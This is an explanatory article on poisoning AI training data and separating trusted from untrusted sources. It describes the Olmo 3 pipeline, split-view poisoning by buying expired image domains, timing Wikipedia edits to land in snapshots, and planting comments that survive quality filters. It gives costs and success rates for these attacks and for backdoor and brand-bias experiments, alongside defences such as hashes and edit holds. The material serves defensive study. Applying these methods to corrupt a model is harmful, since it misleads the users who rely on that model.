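# Separating Trusted from Untrusted Data in AI Training

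## How training data is mixed, and what a trust boundary is

An AI language model learns from a large body of text, most of it written by strangers. Developers combine licensed archives, public datasets, copies of the open web, the work of paid contractors, conversations with users and text from other models. Anyone who can write to one of these sources can, in principle, influence the model. Separating trusted from untrusted data means knowing which sources outsiders can write to and preventing material from those sources from influencing the model unchecked.

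The concern is data poisoning, which means adding or altering training data to change how the trained model behaves. The change may be general, such as a lean towards one company's products, or it may be a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) note that random errors in training data do little harm to large models, while tiny amounts of deliberately chosen error can cause specific failures. In earlier experiments, some attacks, including backdoors, had succeeded with 0.001% of the training data poisoned.

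### From a web page to a weight update

The training pipeline is the sequence of steps that collects, filters and mixes data and feeds it to a model in training. Most companies keep theirs private. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published all of theirs, including the data, for a family of models with 7 and 32 billion weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Suppose a local newspaper's report on a new bridge, with one reader's comment beneath it, enters that pipeline.

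Common Crawl, a non-profit that periodically copies much of the public web, fetches the page. Ettinger and colleagues started from 104 of these copies, which held 252.6 billion documents. A program then strips out menus and page code and keeps the running text, usually including the comment. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that readers' comments are generally in the plain text of the pages that crawlers store.

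Simple rules then dropped pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages not in English. That left 38.8 billion documents. Deduplication removed exact copies, then near copies, then long passages that recur across pages, leaving 9.7 billion documents, about 4% of the original crawl. One classifier sorted these into 24 topics, and another scored them for quality. The second is a quality filter, an automatic rule or classifier that drops text it scores as poorly written or uninformative.

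The team decided how much of each source and topic to use by training many very small models on different mixtures and predicting from their scores which mixture would do best. It then discarded the lowest-scoring web pages and repeated the highest-scoring ones, up to seven times.

Pretraining, the first and largest training stage, teaches the model to predict this text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The smaller Olmo 3 model trained on 5.93 trillion tokens, then on another 100 billion with more mathematics, code and exercises that other models wrote. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant or agent. Post-training for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 used about 2.3 million worked examples, 200,000 pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning (rewarding good answers) on roughly 100,000 prompts.

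Only the blocklist filters the web text by origin, and it rejects only addresses already known to be bad. The newspaper's address is not on it, so the comment gets through under the newspaper's name.

### Who can write to each source

The bridge report came from a web crawl. Developers also use several other kinds of sources, which differ a good deal in who can write to them.

- Licensed and in-house data: the publisher's staff or the developer's own. An outsider needs an account or an accomplice, unless the archive includes contributions from readers.
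- Public datasets: the maintainers, plus everyone who could write to whatever the maintainers collected. The chain can be long. Ettinger and colleagues took their scientific preprints from a dataset called Proof-Pile-2, whose makers had taken them from another called RedPajama.
- Web crawls: anyone with a website, anyone who can post on someone else's, and anyone who buys a web address after its owner lets it lapse.
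- Contractor data: the contractor's workers. The developer may know the firm and not the person typing.
- User conversations and ratings: anyone with an account. A public collection of real chatbot conversations supplied about 3% of the prompts for the worked examples behind the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model, and a fifth of the prompts for the paired answers. Other models wrote the answers, so users controlled the questions only.
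- Output of other models: the company that runs the other model and, at one remove, anyone who wrote the text that model was working from. The Olmo 3 team had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini turn Reddit threads into quiz questions, and used 5.9 billion tokens of them. Rewriting of this sort is a weak check. Graf and colleagues found that it removed the cruder kinds of planted text but carried about two-thirds of planted claims through.

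A source is trusted if the developer knows who can write to it and checks their changes before using the data. It is untrusted if outsiders can write to it without an effective check. Licensed archives can often qualify as trusted, but an open crawl cannot. For sources in between, trust depends on provenance, the record of where the data came from and who has changed it since.

Untrusted sources make up a substantial share of training data. The table below breaks down Dolma 3, the pretraining corpus of Olmo 3. The first column of figures shows the number of documents in the pool the team collected, and the second shows the number of tokens in the mix the models trained on.

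| Source | Documents in the pool | Tokens in the final mix |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl web pages | 97% | 76.1% |
| Science PDFs from academic sites | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| Code from GitHub | 1.7% | 6.9% |
| Mathematical web pages, also from Common Crawl | 0.2% | 2.6% |
| Preprints with their LaTeX notation | 0.04% | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.067% | 0.04% |

Graf and colleagues use the document figures, 97% against 0.067%, to argue that research on poisoning has concentrated on a very small part of the data. The web's lead shrinks when measured in tokens, partly because PDFs are long (about 9,600 tokens on average, against 840 for a web page) and partly because the team repeated code and mathematics several times, but it remains very large. Verifying every line of Wikipedia would secure less than 0.05% of the tokens the model is trained on.

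### Several authors in one batch

Until training starts, a careful developer can still tell the sources apart because the files sit in separate folders. Training then mixes the documents. *What is the Best Sequence Length for BABYLM?* (2025) describes the common procedure at a small scale, which is to shuffle the documents, convert them to tokens, and cut the result into chunks of equal length. For Olmo 3 the chunks were 8,192 tokens long, and the smaller model processed 512 of them, or about four million tokens, at each step. The group of chunks processed in one step is called a batch.

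For each token in the batch, the training software computes a gradient, the set of directions in which the weights would have to move to make that token easier to predict. It then averages the gradients over all the tokens and moves the weights a small step in the resulting direction.

Take a toy batch of 2,000 tokens. It holds an encyclopedia article (1,000 tokens), a file of Python code (600) and the newspaper page (400, of which the reader's comment makes up 50). Write g for the average gradient over the tokens of each text and η for the size of the step. Then

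new weights = old weights − η × (0.5 g_article + 0.3 g_code + 0.175 g_report + 0.025 g_comment)

How much a text counts in the training loss depends only on its length. A token of the comment counts as much as a token of the article, and both update the same weights. The developer may still have a record of the page's address, and the comment's style may give the model a hint about its author, but the loss doesn't use either as a measure of trust. The address would be misleading anyway, because it attributes the comment to the newspaper.

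In a real batch of four million tokens, the comment's share is about 0.001%, but averaging over the batch doesn't solve the problem. Ordinary mistakes push the weights in many directions and largely cancel, whereas poisoned documents all push the same way. If they concern something that no other document touches, nothing counteracts them, which helps to explain how a few hundred documents can be enough.

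MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses includes a similar mistake, *CWE-501*, in which a program puts trusted and untrusted data into the same data structure. The entry describes a trust boundary as a line through a program, with untrusted data on one side and data assumed to be trustworthy on the other. Data crosses the line by being validated. MITRE warns that if the boundary isn't well maintained, programmers lose track of which data they have validated and end up using some that they haven't. In a training pipeline, the trust boundary is a point where data must pass a check before developers treat it as trusted. A shuffled batch is a clear case of the mixed data structure, so any boundary based on a document's origin has to come before shuffling, or the origin has to be recorded with the text.

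### Curated is not the same as trusted

Throwing away 96% of the crawl curates the data but does not create a trust boundary. Curated data is selected for quality, and it may or may not come from a trusted source.

The best-scoring web pages in Dolma 3 are curated but still untrusted. Ettinger and colleagues trained their quality classifier to distinguish good text from ordinary web text, with the good examples drawn partly from answers on a Reddit forum and chatbot conversations with members of the public. The classifier scores pages by how closely they resemble those examples, so a fluent, informative page by someone with bad intentions can also score well, and pages with high enough scores are repeated in the mix. Graf and colleagues tested a similar case by replacing real comments with planted ones in a simulation, and found no significant difference in how the filters treated them.

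Trusted data can also be low quality. For example, a company may keep an archive of meeting minutes that only staff can edit, with a colleague reviewing each change. The source is trusted, but much of the text is repetitive, badly typed and out of date, so a quality filter would probably drop most of it.

So quality filtering can work as designed and still fail as a security measure. Quality is easy to confuse with trustworthiness because publishers with strong editorial control tend to produce good prose. But an attacker can imitate that prose without having such control.

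### The older rule: nothing flows up

The idea of keeping low-trust data away from high-trust data is about fifty years old. Computer security in the 1970s was mostly about secrecy, and its formal rules stopped classified information from leaking to people without clearance. In MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), written for the US Air Force, Kenneth Biba instead addressed what he called sabotage, meaning improper changes to data or programs that others rely on.

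His example was a database of interstate transport routes. It doesn't matter who reads it, but military logistics would depend on it in an emergency, so very few people should be able to change it. Information can also be highly sensitive but deserve little confidence. Purdue University's *Integrity*, a set of lecture slides on the model, gives the example of information from a spy.

Biba gave every program and every piece of data an integrity level. Under his strict policy a program may read only data at its own level or above, and may write only to data at its own level or below. Put the two together for a training run, which reads documents and writes weights:

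level(weights) ≤ level(training run) ≤ level(every document it reads)

Under Biba's integrity rules, information cannot pass from a low level to a high one, even through a long chain of programs and files. By this standard, one unchecked comment in the training data is enough to keep the weights from getting a high rating, and a model trained on the open web gets the lowest. Biba also made clear that integrity does not guarantee quality. A system has integrity if it keeps to a defined standard, whether or not that standard is any good. The same distinction separates trusted data from curated data.

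The strict policy was one of several in MITRE's report, and three of them correspond fairly well to a model developer's options for handling an untrusted source.

The developer can exclude untrusted data, as the strict policy does. Biba acknowledged that this makes a great deal of data unreadable. For Dolma 3, dropping everything from Common Crawl would remove almost 79% of the training tokens.

The developer can check untrusted data before admitting it. Biba's ring policy lets a program read anything but makes the program responsible for validating what it reads. This is much more flexible, but its protection depends on the validation. With 9.7 billion documents, the check has to be automatic, and the common filters test for quality, not trustworthiness.

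The developer can instead admit the source and limit its influence. The closest parallel, though a loose one, is Biba's low-water mark policy, under which a program may read low-level data but then drops to that level and can no longer modify anything above it. That policy restricts what the program can do after reading the data, whereas a model developer would more often try to limit the data's effect on the model, by capping its share of the mix, giving its gradients less weight or confining its influence to one part of the model.

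Biba disliked the low-water mark in practice because a program that had dropped a level could recover only by starting over. Models have a similar problem. Graf and colleagues point out that undoing poison in pretraining data may require retraining from scratch. Pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors.

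## Wikipedia snapshots and expired web domains

Checking training data protects a model only if the data is still the same when training starts. Programmers call a failure of this kind a time-of-check to time-of-use bug. For example, a program confirms that a file is harmless, someone swaps the file, and the program opens the new one. Public datasets have the same gap between check and use, but it lasts for months or years instead of a fraction of a second.

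Carlini and colleagues measured how easily an outsider could poison ten image datasets and Wikipedia. They call the image attack split-view poisoning because the maintainer and a later user see different content at the same address. In the Wikipedia attack, which they call frontrunning poisoning, an edit that survives for a few minutes on the live site ends up in a permanent copy.

### Buying an address on the list

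In 2021, the German non-profit LAION released LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million web addresses of images, each paired with a caption. Anyone who wants to train on the collection runs a program that downloads whatever is at each address. Maintainers publish lists instead of the images because the images would take up too much space (several hundred terabytes for LAION's later set of five billion) and copying them raises privacy and copyright problems.

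The list of image addresses and captions stays fixed, but the images at those addresses can change. Website owners rent their domain names, and when a business closes or somebody forgets to renew, the name goes back on sale. The next buyer decides what every old address on that domain returns. The buyer can't change the captions but controls the images paired with them in every later download.

To find out how much of each dataset was for sale, Carlini and colleagues looked up all of its domains in May and August 2022, running the lookups from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if all the lookups failed, and as buyable if it had expired and a registrar was offering it. The table shows their results for seven of the datasets.

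| Dataset and release year | Entries | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) | Downloads a month (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en, 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |
| COYO-700M, 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-400M, 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| CC-3M (Conceptual Captions), 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| VGG Face, 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | 0.17% | 3 |
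| FaceScrub, 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| PubFig, 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |

Older lists have generally decayed more, but even a new list can contain expired domains. On the day COYO-700M was released, the team found that 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that anyone could buy for less than $1,000 in total. Its makers had taken nearly a year to collect it, and some of the domains collected early had expired before the release.

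At 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of either LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or COYO-700M (about 75,000) for $60 a year. The team used 0.01% as its yardstick because Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, had planted a backdoor by poisoning that share of a dataset, 300 images out of 3 million. They had needed to poison only three images to make a model mislabel one particular picture.

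But in that experiment the attacker could also write the captions, and the dataset was less than a hundredth the size of LAION-400M. Carlini and colleagues therefore repeated the test on a private copy of LAION-400M, leaving the captions alone. For each target, they replaced 1,000 images from buyable domains and trained a model that learns to match pictures with captions. The model gave the chosen picture the wrong label for 60% of the targets. When the aim was to make an image safety filter reject a harmless picture, the attack worked for 90%. Each attack replaced 0.00025% of the dataset, about one-fortieth of the share that $60 could buy.

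### Downloads in the logs, but no attacker

An expired domain matters only if people still download the dataset's images. Many of these datasets were years old, so most users might already have had copies. To find out, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset, set them to return an error instead of an image, and logged requests for a year from August 2022.

The purchased domains received about 15 million requests a month, some of them from ordinary web crawlers and other visitors who weren't downloading a dataset. The team therefore counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's addresses on the purchased domains, sent requests to all six domains, and directed at least half of its requests to that dataset. This rule misses anyone who spreads a download over several machines. Even so, the team counted more than 800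 downloads in six months that a hostile owner of the domains could have poisoned. About three-quarters of the traffic came from one free program, img2dataset, so it is an obvious place to add a defence.

To check whether anyone had already done this, the team searched for domains that had changed hands since the dataset's release and now served different images. In CC-3M, for which they had the original images, they found one such domain, bought by a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. An exact comparison of files turned up two more, but in both cases the original owner had let the registration lapse, renewed it, and re-encoded the images. They found no suspicious domain in LAION-400M.

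The LAION result is weaker evidence, because so many images had changed for innocent reasons. By August 2022, about 183 million of its images no longer matched the originals, across 4.2 million of its 5.6 million domains. The team inspected a sample of a few thousand of those domains, so an attack on a few hundred images could have gone unnoticed. The search ended in 2022 and could not have found later attacks.

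### What a hash costs

The standard remedy is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes at all. The maintainer hashes each image when first collecting it and publishes the hash next to the image's address. The user's download program hashes each file it receives and discards any whose hash differs from the published one. With a strong hash function such as SHA-256, a new domain owner has no practical way to produce a different image that passes this check.

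Enforcing the hashes stops split-view poisoning completely, but it also discards many harmless images. Carlini and colleagues had a 2018 copy of CC-3M and downloaded the images again from the same addresses in 2023. Of the original 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. Site owners had resized, cropped or recompressed the other 1.8 million, or replaced them with sharper versions. A user who enforces the hashes loses these images, which are 62% of those still available and nearly all harmless.

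Perceptual hashes, which COYO-700M includes, would keep more of the data because they are meant to stay the same when an image is resized. Carlini and colleagues reject them as a defence because an attacker can alter a poisoned image until it has the expected hash. No one has an efficient way to tell resized images from poisoned ones at this scale, so developers have to choose between losing data and accepting some risk.

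A matching hash also does not make a source fully trusted. It shows that the user received the same file as the maintainer, who probably never looked at it. If a domain had changed owners before the maintainer computed the hash, the new owner's file would pass every later check. Hashes are therefore most useful when the maintainer computes them during the original crawl.

Peer reviewers for a 2024 security conference objected that the paper's attack exposes no new flaw because it works only where standard integrity protection is missing. Carlini and colleagues agreed that the attack requires this, but replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked the protection. The reviewers were right that the flaw was not new, but for anyone running a training pipeline, it matters more that hardly anybody used a well-known protection.

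The maintainers of six datasets, including CC-3M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B, published SHA-256 hashes after the team contacted them. Three datasets released after the paper first circulated (MMC4, RefinedWeb and OBELISC) had no hashes. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) report that CommonPool, a 2023 list of 12.8 billion captioned images, includes a hash for each image. They also report that CommonPool and its smaller versions have been downloaded 2.2 million times. Every user of the list has to fetch the images from the web again.

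After researchers discovered links to child abuse images in LAION-5B, LAION (2024) also used the hashes it had computed because of the poisoning study to find such links. It compared the hashes with lists from child protection organisations and removed 2,236 links without anyone having to open them. The cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, lets users reject any image that has changed since early 2023. LAION describes these hashes as MD5, whereas Carlini and colleagues refer to SHA-256. MD5 is older and weaker, and a poor choice for new work, because one person can create two files with the same hash. However, creating a file that matches a hash somebody else has already published is much harder.

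Published hashes don't protect users if the download program doesn't check them. FaceScrub and PubFig had hashes before the study, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them. Carlini and colleagues added a checking option to img2dataset. The program computes a SHA-256 hash of every image by default, but it compares that hash with a published one only if the user turns the option on, so users who leave it off are still exposed even when the dataset provides hashes.

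New lists of addresses keep appearing. In 2026 LAION offered 1.3 billion video addresses as part of a collection called LAION-BVD, and the description in LAION's *Dataset Versions* mentions metadata but no hashes. The videos LAION processed are on YouTube, Vimeo and Dailymotion, whose domains are unlikely to lapse. The remaining risk is that account holders could change the videos in whatever ways the platforms allow. LAION also hosts the clips themselves for several smaller subsets, and anyone who uses those copies avoids this risk.

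### Edits that outlive their correction

An attacker can tamper with Wikipedia without buying an expired domain, because anyone can edit it. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, which is enough to protect most readers. But model developers work from a snapshot, a copy of the site saved at one moment. A bad edit that volunteers haven't yet undone when the snapshot is taken stays in that copy permanently.

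At the time of the study, Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, copied the English edition twice a month. Each copy took nearly a day and covered the articles in a fixed order, so the time an article would be copied could usually be predicted to within about half an hour. Without making any edits themselves, Carlini and colleagues used the wording of editors' comments to identify reversions in 18 months of Wikipedia's public edit history, then measured how long each reverted edit had lasted. About 32% had lasted more than an hour.

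They combined the two measurements to estimate that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. The estimate is cautious on timing because they counted an edit as a success only if it would have been in place throughout the period when the snapshot could have reached the article. It also assumes a single attempt per article.

In another respect, 6.5% is far too high. English Wikipedia had about 6.5 million articles in 2022, so 6.5% would be about 420,000 articles, and Wikipedia's bans and limits on rapid editing would stop any attacker long before they edited that many. The figure is more useful as the chance that a single edit gets into the snapshot, which is about one in fifteen, averaged over all articles. Those odds could be good enough for an attacker who needs a few hundred documents.

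For the 35 non-English editions that the team could analyse, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 were more exposed than the English edition. Smaller editions take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, which makes the snapshot process more regular. Developers also rely on Wikipedia more heavily in languages with little other text. Google trained the multilingual version of BERT, an early language model, entirely on Wikipedia in 104 languages.

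### Favouring a source raises the stakes

How much a poisoned article matters depends on how often the model reads it. According to *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Wikipedia is in virtually all pretraining mixtures and developers often give it extra weight. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), has the clearest published example, though an old one. OpenAI sampled the sources it considered better more often than their size warranted:

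| Source in GPT-3's training data | Size in tokens | Share of the training mix | Average number of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, after filtering | 410 billion | 60% | 0.44 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 3% | 3.4 |

GPT-3's training data included the average Wikipedia article 3.4 times but only 44% of the filtered web pages, so a false sentence in Wikipedia had 7.7 times the expected weight of the same sentence on an ordinary web page. If an attacker had somehow rewritten all of that 6.5% of articles, and these were of average length, the poison would have made up about 0.2% of GPT-3's training data. If OpenAI had sampled Wikipedia at the same rate as the web, the share would have been about 0.025%.

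OpenAI gave Wikipedia extra weight because of its quality, which was a good reason. But the extra weight applies to everything in the snapshot, including an edit that a volunteer removed ten minutes after the snapshot was taken. A developer who repeats a source in training therefore has more reason to check it.

Wikipedia's share of training data has fallen from over 75% of the words for BERT to 3% of GPT-3's mix and 0.04% of Olmo 3's tokens. The same attack on Olmo 3 would reach about 0.003% of the training data, which is still above the 0.001% at which some earlier attacks on other kinds of models succeeded.

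### Paying in freshness

Carlini and colleagues propose two changes to the way Wikimedia makes its snapshots. One is to copy the articles in random order. Suppose the copying takes 24 hours and a volunteer removes a bad edit after 2.5 hours, the average for English Wikipedia. An attacker who can't predict when the snapshot will reach an article has to hope that it falls within those 2.5 hours:

share of articles protected = 1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 0.896

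The paper gives this as 89.5%. The remaining 10.5% can't be compared directly with the earlier 6.5%, because it applies to an edit that stands for the full 2.5 hours, while the 6.5% allows for the many edits that are reverted sooner and for errors in the attacker's timing. The team did not recompute the 6.5% with a shuffled order, so the actual improvement is unknown. The formula also uses the average reversion time, although the times vary widely. About one reverted edit in ten lasts longer than a day, and random order offers no protection against those.

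The other proposal is for Wikimedia to copy an article, hold the copy for a fixed period, and apply any corrections made in that time before releasing it. Wikimedia would accept corrections only from trusted moderators, because an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to delete good text. Of the bad edits that English Wikipedia's editors eventually catch, they undo about 50% within five minutes and 90% within a day. Extending the hold from five minutes to a day would therefore cut the share of these edits left in the released copy from about 50% to 10%.

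A one-day hold makes the text a day older. This matters very little for pretraining, because a developer who downloads a monthly snapshot already has text that is two weeks old on average and then spends weeks training on it. It would be a serious drawback for a product that answers questions about today's news. Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service, sells a feed of every change as it happens, and a one-day hold would defeat the purpose of that feed.

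Holding edits for longer brings diminishing returns. In *spike_T426469_revert_window.md*, Wikimedia engineer xcollazo (2026) measured how long each of 467 million reverted edits had stood.

| Time since the edit | Share of reverted edits already undone |
|---|---|
| 48 hours | 55% |
| 7 days | 62% |
| 30 days | 70% |
| 90 days | 77% |
| 1 year | 87% |

These figures are much lower than the 90% after one day for English Wikipedia, but the two sets measure different things. The engineer counted every kind of reversion on every Wikimedia project, including small dictionaries where nearly all reversions come in a later month. Many of the reversions counted are probably routine tidying. Only the shape of the curve carries over. Waiting a month instead of two days adds 15 percentage points but makes the data four weeks older.

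A hold of any length does not help against an edit that nobody ever notices. Both sets of figures omit such edits because they cover only edits that somebody undid. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that a patient attacker could make changes that look reasonable to human reviewers and affect only the model. Articles with few regular editors are the most vulnerable, so an average for a whole encyclopedia overstates how well they are protected.

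In January 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation decided to publish a new set of exports and to produce snapshots once a month instead of twice, according to *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a ticket on its public task tracker. In the ticket, staff recommend the new files because they are more stable, without mentioning poisoning, random order or a hold. The old system still produces the file of current articles that many text projects start from, so the predictability that Carlini and colleagues measured may well persist there.

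Monthly snapshots give an attacker half as many opportunities as twice-monthly ones, but a bad snapshot remains the latest one for twice as long. The data also gets more out of date between snapshots. One user complained on the ticket that the unannounced end of the mid-month snapshot had broken several people's workflows.

The new exports would be a natural place to hold edits before publication. They draw on a running record of page changes, and the original plan in the Wikimedia Foundation's *Dumps 2.0 Phase I* allowed up to two days between the data and the published files. That delay would be a defence if the export applied the reversions made during it. Otherwise, an edit reverted on the second day would still appear in the export.

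Developers can correct a snapshot without waiting for Wikimedia, because the edit history is public. They can take a month-old snapshot, find which captured versions trusted editors have since reverted, and substitute the corrected text before training. This takes some computing and leaves the Wikipedia text a month out of date, but Wikipedia makes up a tiny part of the training data. Governments included similar defences in their 2025 guidance on data security.

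Most of the tokens come from the open web, which is harder to protect. Common Crawl has no verified original to hash and no editors to catch a bad page during a hold. A sudden change to a page isn't suspicious either, since web pages change all the time. Carlini and colleagues suggest accepting a caption or claim only if it appears on many separate websites, which would force an attacker to control more of them. They leave the details to future work, and the method offers less protection where one person can post on thousands of other people's sites, as Graf and colleagues showed with comment sections.

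## Comment sections and sites built to be scraped

An attacker who can't buy an expired domain or time a Wikipedia edit can still post comments on other people's websites. Graf and colleagues asked how much of that text would end up in a training corpus. They assumed an attacker who doesn't know which pages a crawler will copy and has no access to the developer's data, code or model. Such an attacker can only post in many places and accept that most of the comments won't reach the corpus. Separating trusted from untrusted text then requires separating an article from the readers' comments on the same page.

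### From the comment box to the corpus

Graf and colleagues' method, HalfLife, breaks a planted comment's route into stages, estimates the share of pages that pass each stage, and multiplies the shares. The shares can be multiplied because the team measured each one only among pages that had passed the earlier stages.

The team searched 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release for signs of comment software and replaced the comments it found with planted texts averaging 37.5 words. It then ran the pages through the text extractor and filters that Olmo 3's developers had published. The team posted nothing on real websites.

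| Stage | What has to happen | Share that gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Page | The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| Extraction | The extractor keeps the comment in the page's plain text | 71.9% |
| Simple rules | The page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% |
| Language | The filters accept the page as English | 40.4% |
| Quality | The page scores above the threshold for its topic | 47.1% |

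The last three stages together let through 5.5% of pages, so

share included = 0.034 × 0.719 × (0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

If someone commented on every page that has a comment section, about 0.13% of all crawled pages would reach the corpus with the planted text still in them. Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, so Graf and colleagues conclude that comments could affect more documents than Wikipedia contains.

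The comparison is rough, with errors in both directions. The 0.13% is a share of all crawled pages, most of which the filters remove, whereas Wikipedia's 0.067% is a share of the documents left after filtering. Pages with a planted comment that remain just before quality filtering would make up 0.28% of all crawled pages. Only about 15% of Olmo 3's crawled pages reached that stage, so nearly 2% of the remaining pages would carry a planted comment.

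However, the 3.4% includes comment sections where a stranger can't post. In a larger count of pages with comments, the team found that only 23% let people post without an account. Counting only those pages lowers the 0.13% to 0.03%, and moderators and spam filters would reduce it further.

Nobody could comment on every page, so the number of attempts an attacker needs is more informative. Graf and colleagues use a target of 250 poisoned documents, which other researchers had found to be enough for a backdoor. At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 randomly chosen pages. Most of those attempts would fail because the page had no comments, and an attacker who skipped such pages would need only about 6,300. Automated spam campaigns can manage either number, so the size of the web gives little protection.

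Anyone can pay to put text ads on thousands of strangers' sites, but Graf and colleagues examined more than a million ad slots in Common Crawl and found no text ads. Almost 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because a browser fetches the ad only when it runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl doesn't run them. The team then loaded 10,000 pages with the scripts running. Most of the ads appeared, but usually in a frame that the browser seals off from the rest of the page, and none of the text the team could extract came from an advertiser. These frames help keep ads out of training data, though ad networks use them for other reasons.

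### A quality filter is not a trust filter

The quality filter gives each page a single score, so it can't keep an article while dropping a comment on it. It also has no information about who wrote which sentence. A 37-word comment is roughly 50 tokens, and the average web page in Dolma 3 has 840, so the score depends mostly on the article. If the article is good, the filter keeps the comment too.

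The filters removed about 94% of the pages with planted comments, but also about 93% of the pages with the original comments, so the losses had little to do with who wrote the comment. An attacker can make up for such losses by posting more comments.

To judge trust, a filter would need information about which parts of the page outsiders could write to. The page's code often contains this information, since comment software usually marks the comments, but the extractor discards the code before any filter runs.

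### What the planted text did to models

Graf and colleagues also trained models on planted text to test whether text that gets into the corpus affects the model. They chose three pairs of rivals (Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna) and wrote 60 short question-and-answer texts for each pair, all favouring the first company. For each pair, they mixed 40 texts into the pretraining data and kept 20 for testing. The five models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and the planted text made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the tokens.

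The team tested each model by comparing the probability it gave to an answer favouring the planted name with the probability it gave to the same answer with the names swapped. An unbiased model would favour the planted name about half the time, and the clean models did so in 52% to 55% of tests. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added, first in the pretrained model and then after clean fine-tuning on chat and safety examples.

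| Parameters | 0.001% poison, pretrained | 0.001% poison, fine-tuned | 0.1% poison, pretrained | 0.1% poison, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +1.8 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +3.1 | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +4.2 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +1.5 | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +2.3 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

The pretrained models clearly shifted towards the planted preference. At the highest rate, the shift was about 20 points for every model size. At the lowest rate, it grew with model size, possibly because the team trained larger models on more text. The largest model's training data contained 20 times as many planted tokens as the smallest's, although the share was the same.

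Fine-tuning removed most of the effect in the larger models. At the highest rate, about 40% of the shift remained in the smallest model and less than 15% in the two largest. The test used only three pairs of names and 20 questions for each, so the two or three points left in the largest model could be noise. The test also measures probabilities, and a model that gives Citroen a slightly higher probability may never recommend one to a user.

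The poisoning rates in the experiment are high for a comment campaign. If one planted comment makes up about 6% of a page, commenting on every page with a comment section would poison around 0.1% of the tokens. The lowest rate in the experiment, 0.001%, would require comments on about one in a hundred of those pages, or nearly 700,000 pages in a Common Crawl release of roughly two billion. Shifting a model's general preferences this way looks like much more work than planting a backdoor.

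### What the defences would throw away

Graf and colleagues propose three changes to the pipeline but do not test them, so the costs have to be estimated from their other figures.

The most direct remedy is comment-aware extraction, in which the extractor removes users' comments or holds them to a stricter standard than the article. This is probably practical, because 85% of the pages with comments use WordPress and so share much of their page code. It would also discard few tokens. But comments contain corrections, practical advice and informal argument that articles often lack, and on a forum every post is a user's contribution, so a strict rule would remove the whole site.

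Another defence is provenance-aware filtering, which would flag pages with open comment forms or give them less weight. By the paper's counts, this would affect about 0.8% of crawled pages. It would penalise the article along with the comments, and it would not stop an attacker who registers an account.

The team's remaining proposal is to compare copies of the same page from different crawls and treat newly added comments as riskier. This resembles the hold periods proposed for Wikipedia, but without editors to correct anything in the meantime. New comments are usually harmless, so filtering them out would also remove legitimate recent discussion. The method also can't assess a page that the crawler has copied only once, or detect a planted comment that was already in the earliest copy.

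Website owners could help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post and moderating more strictly. WordPress's default settings let the team post without an account on a private test site, so changing those defaults might protect more training data than any one developer could.

These figures all come from one crawl and one developer's English-language filters, and commercial crawlers may behave differently. Graf and colleagues expect smaller languages to be more exposed, because an attacker needs less text to make up a large share of what exists in them.

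### A service that generates faulty code

People who run their own websites can serve bad data to AI crawlers without posting it in comment sections. In January 2026, opponents of AI development launched Poison Fountain, a service that gives site owners an endless supply of faulty code and text for this purpose. According to Futurism, which drew on reporting by The Register, an insider said the project's members work for major US AI companies. Their stated aim is to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems".

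At the launch it was unclear whether developers could easily filter the material out. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this for code in *Anti-AI in the Wild*. They collected 2,000 responses from the service in August 2026, and three of the researchers checked a sample of 322 for invented facts, misused programming interfaces and broken logic. They found at least one of these faults in 66.5% of the code and 69.6% of the text. One program, for instance, had the two branches of a condition swapped. The published filters of StarCoder2, an open model for programming, passed 93.6% of the code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary GitHub files.

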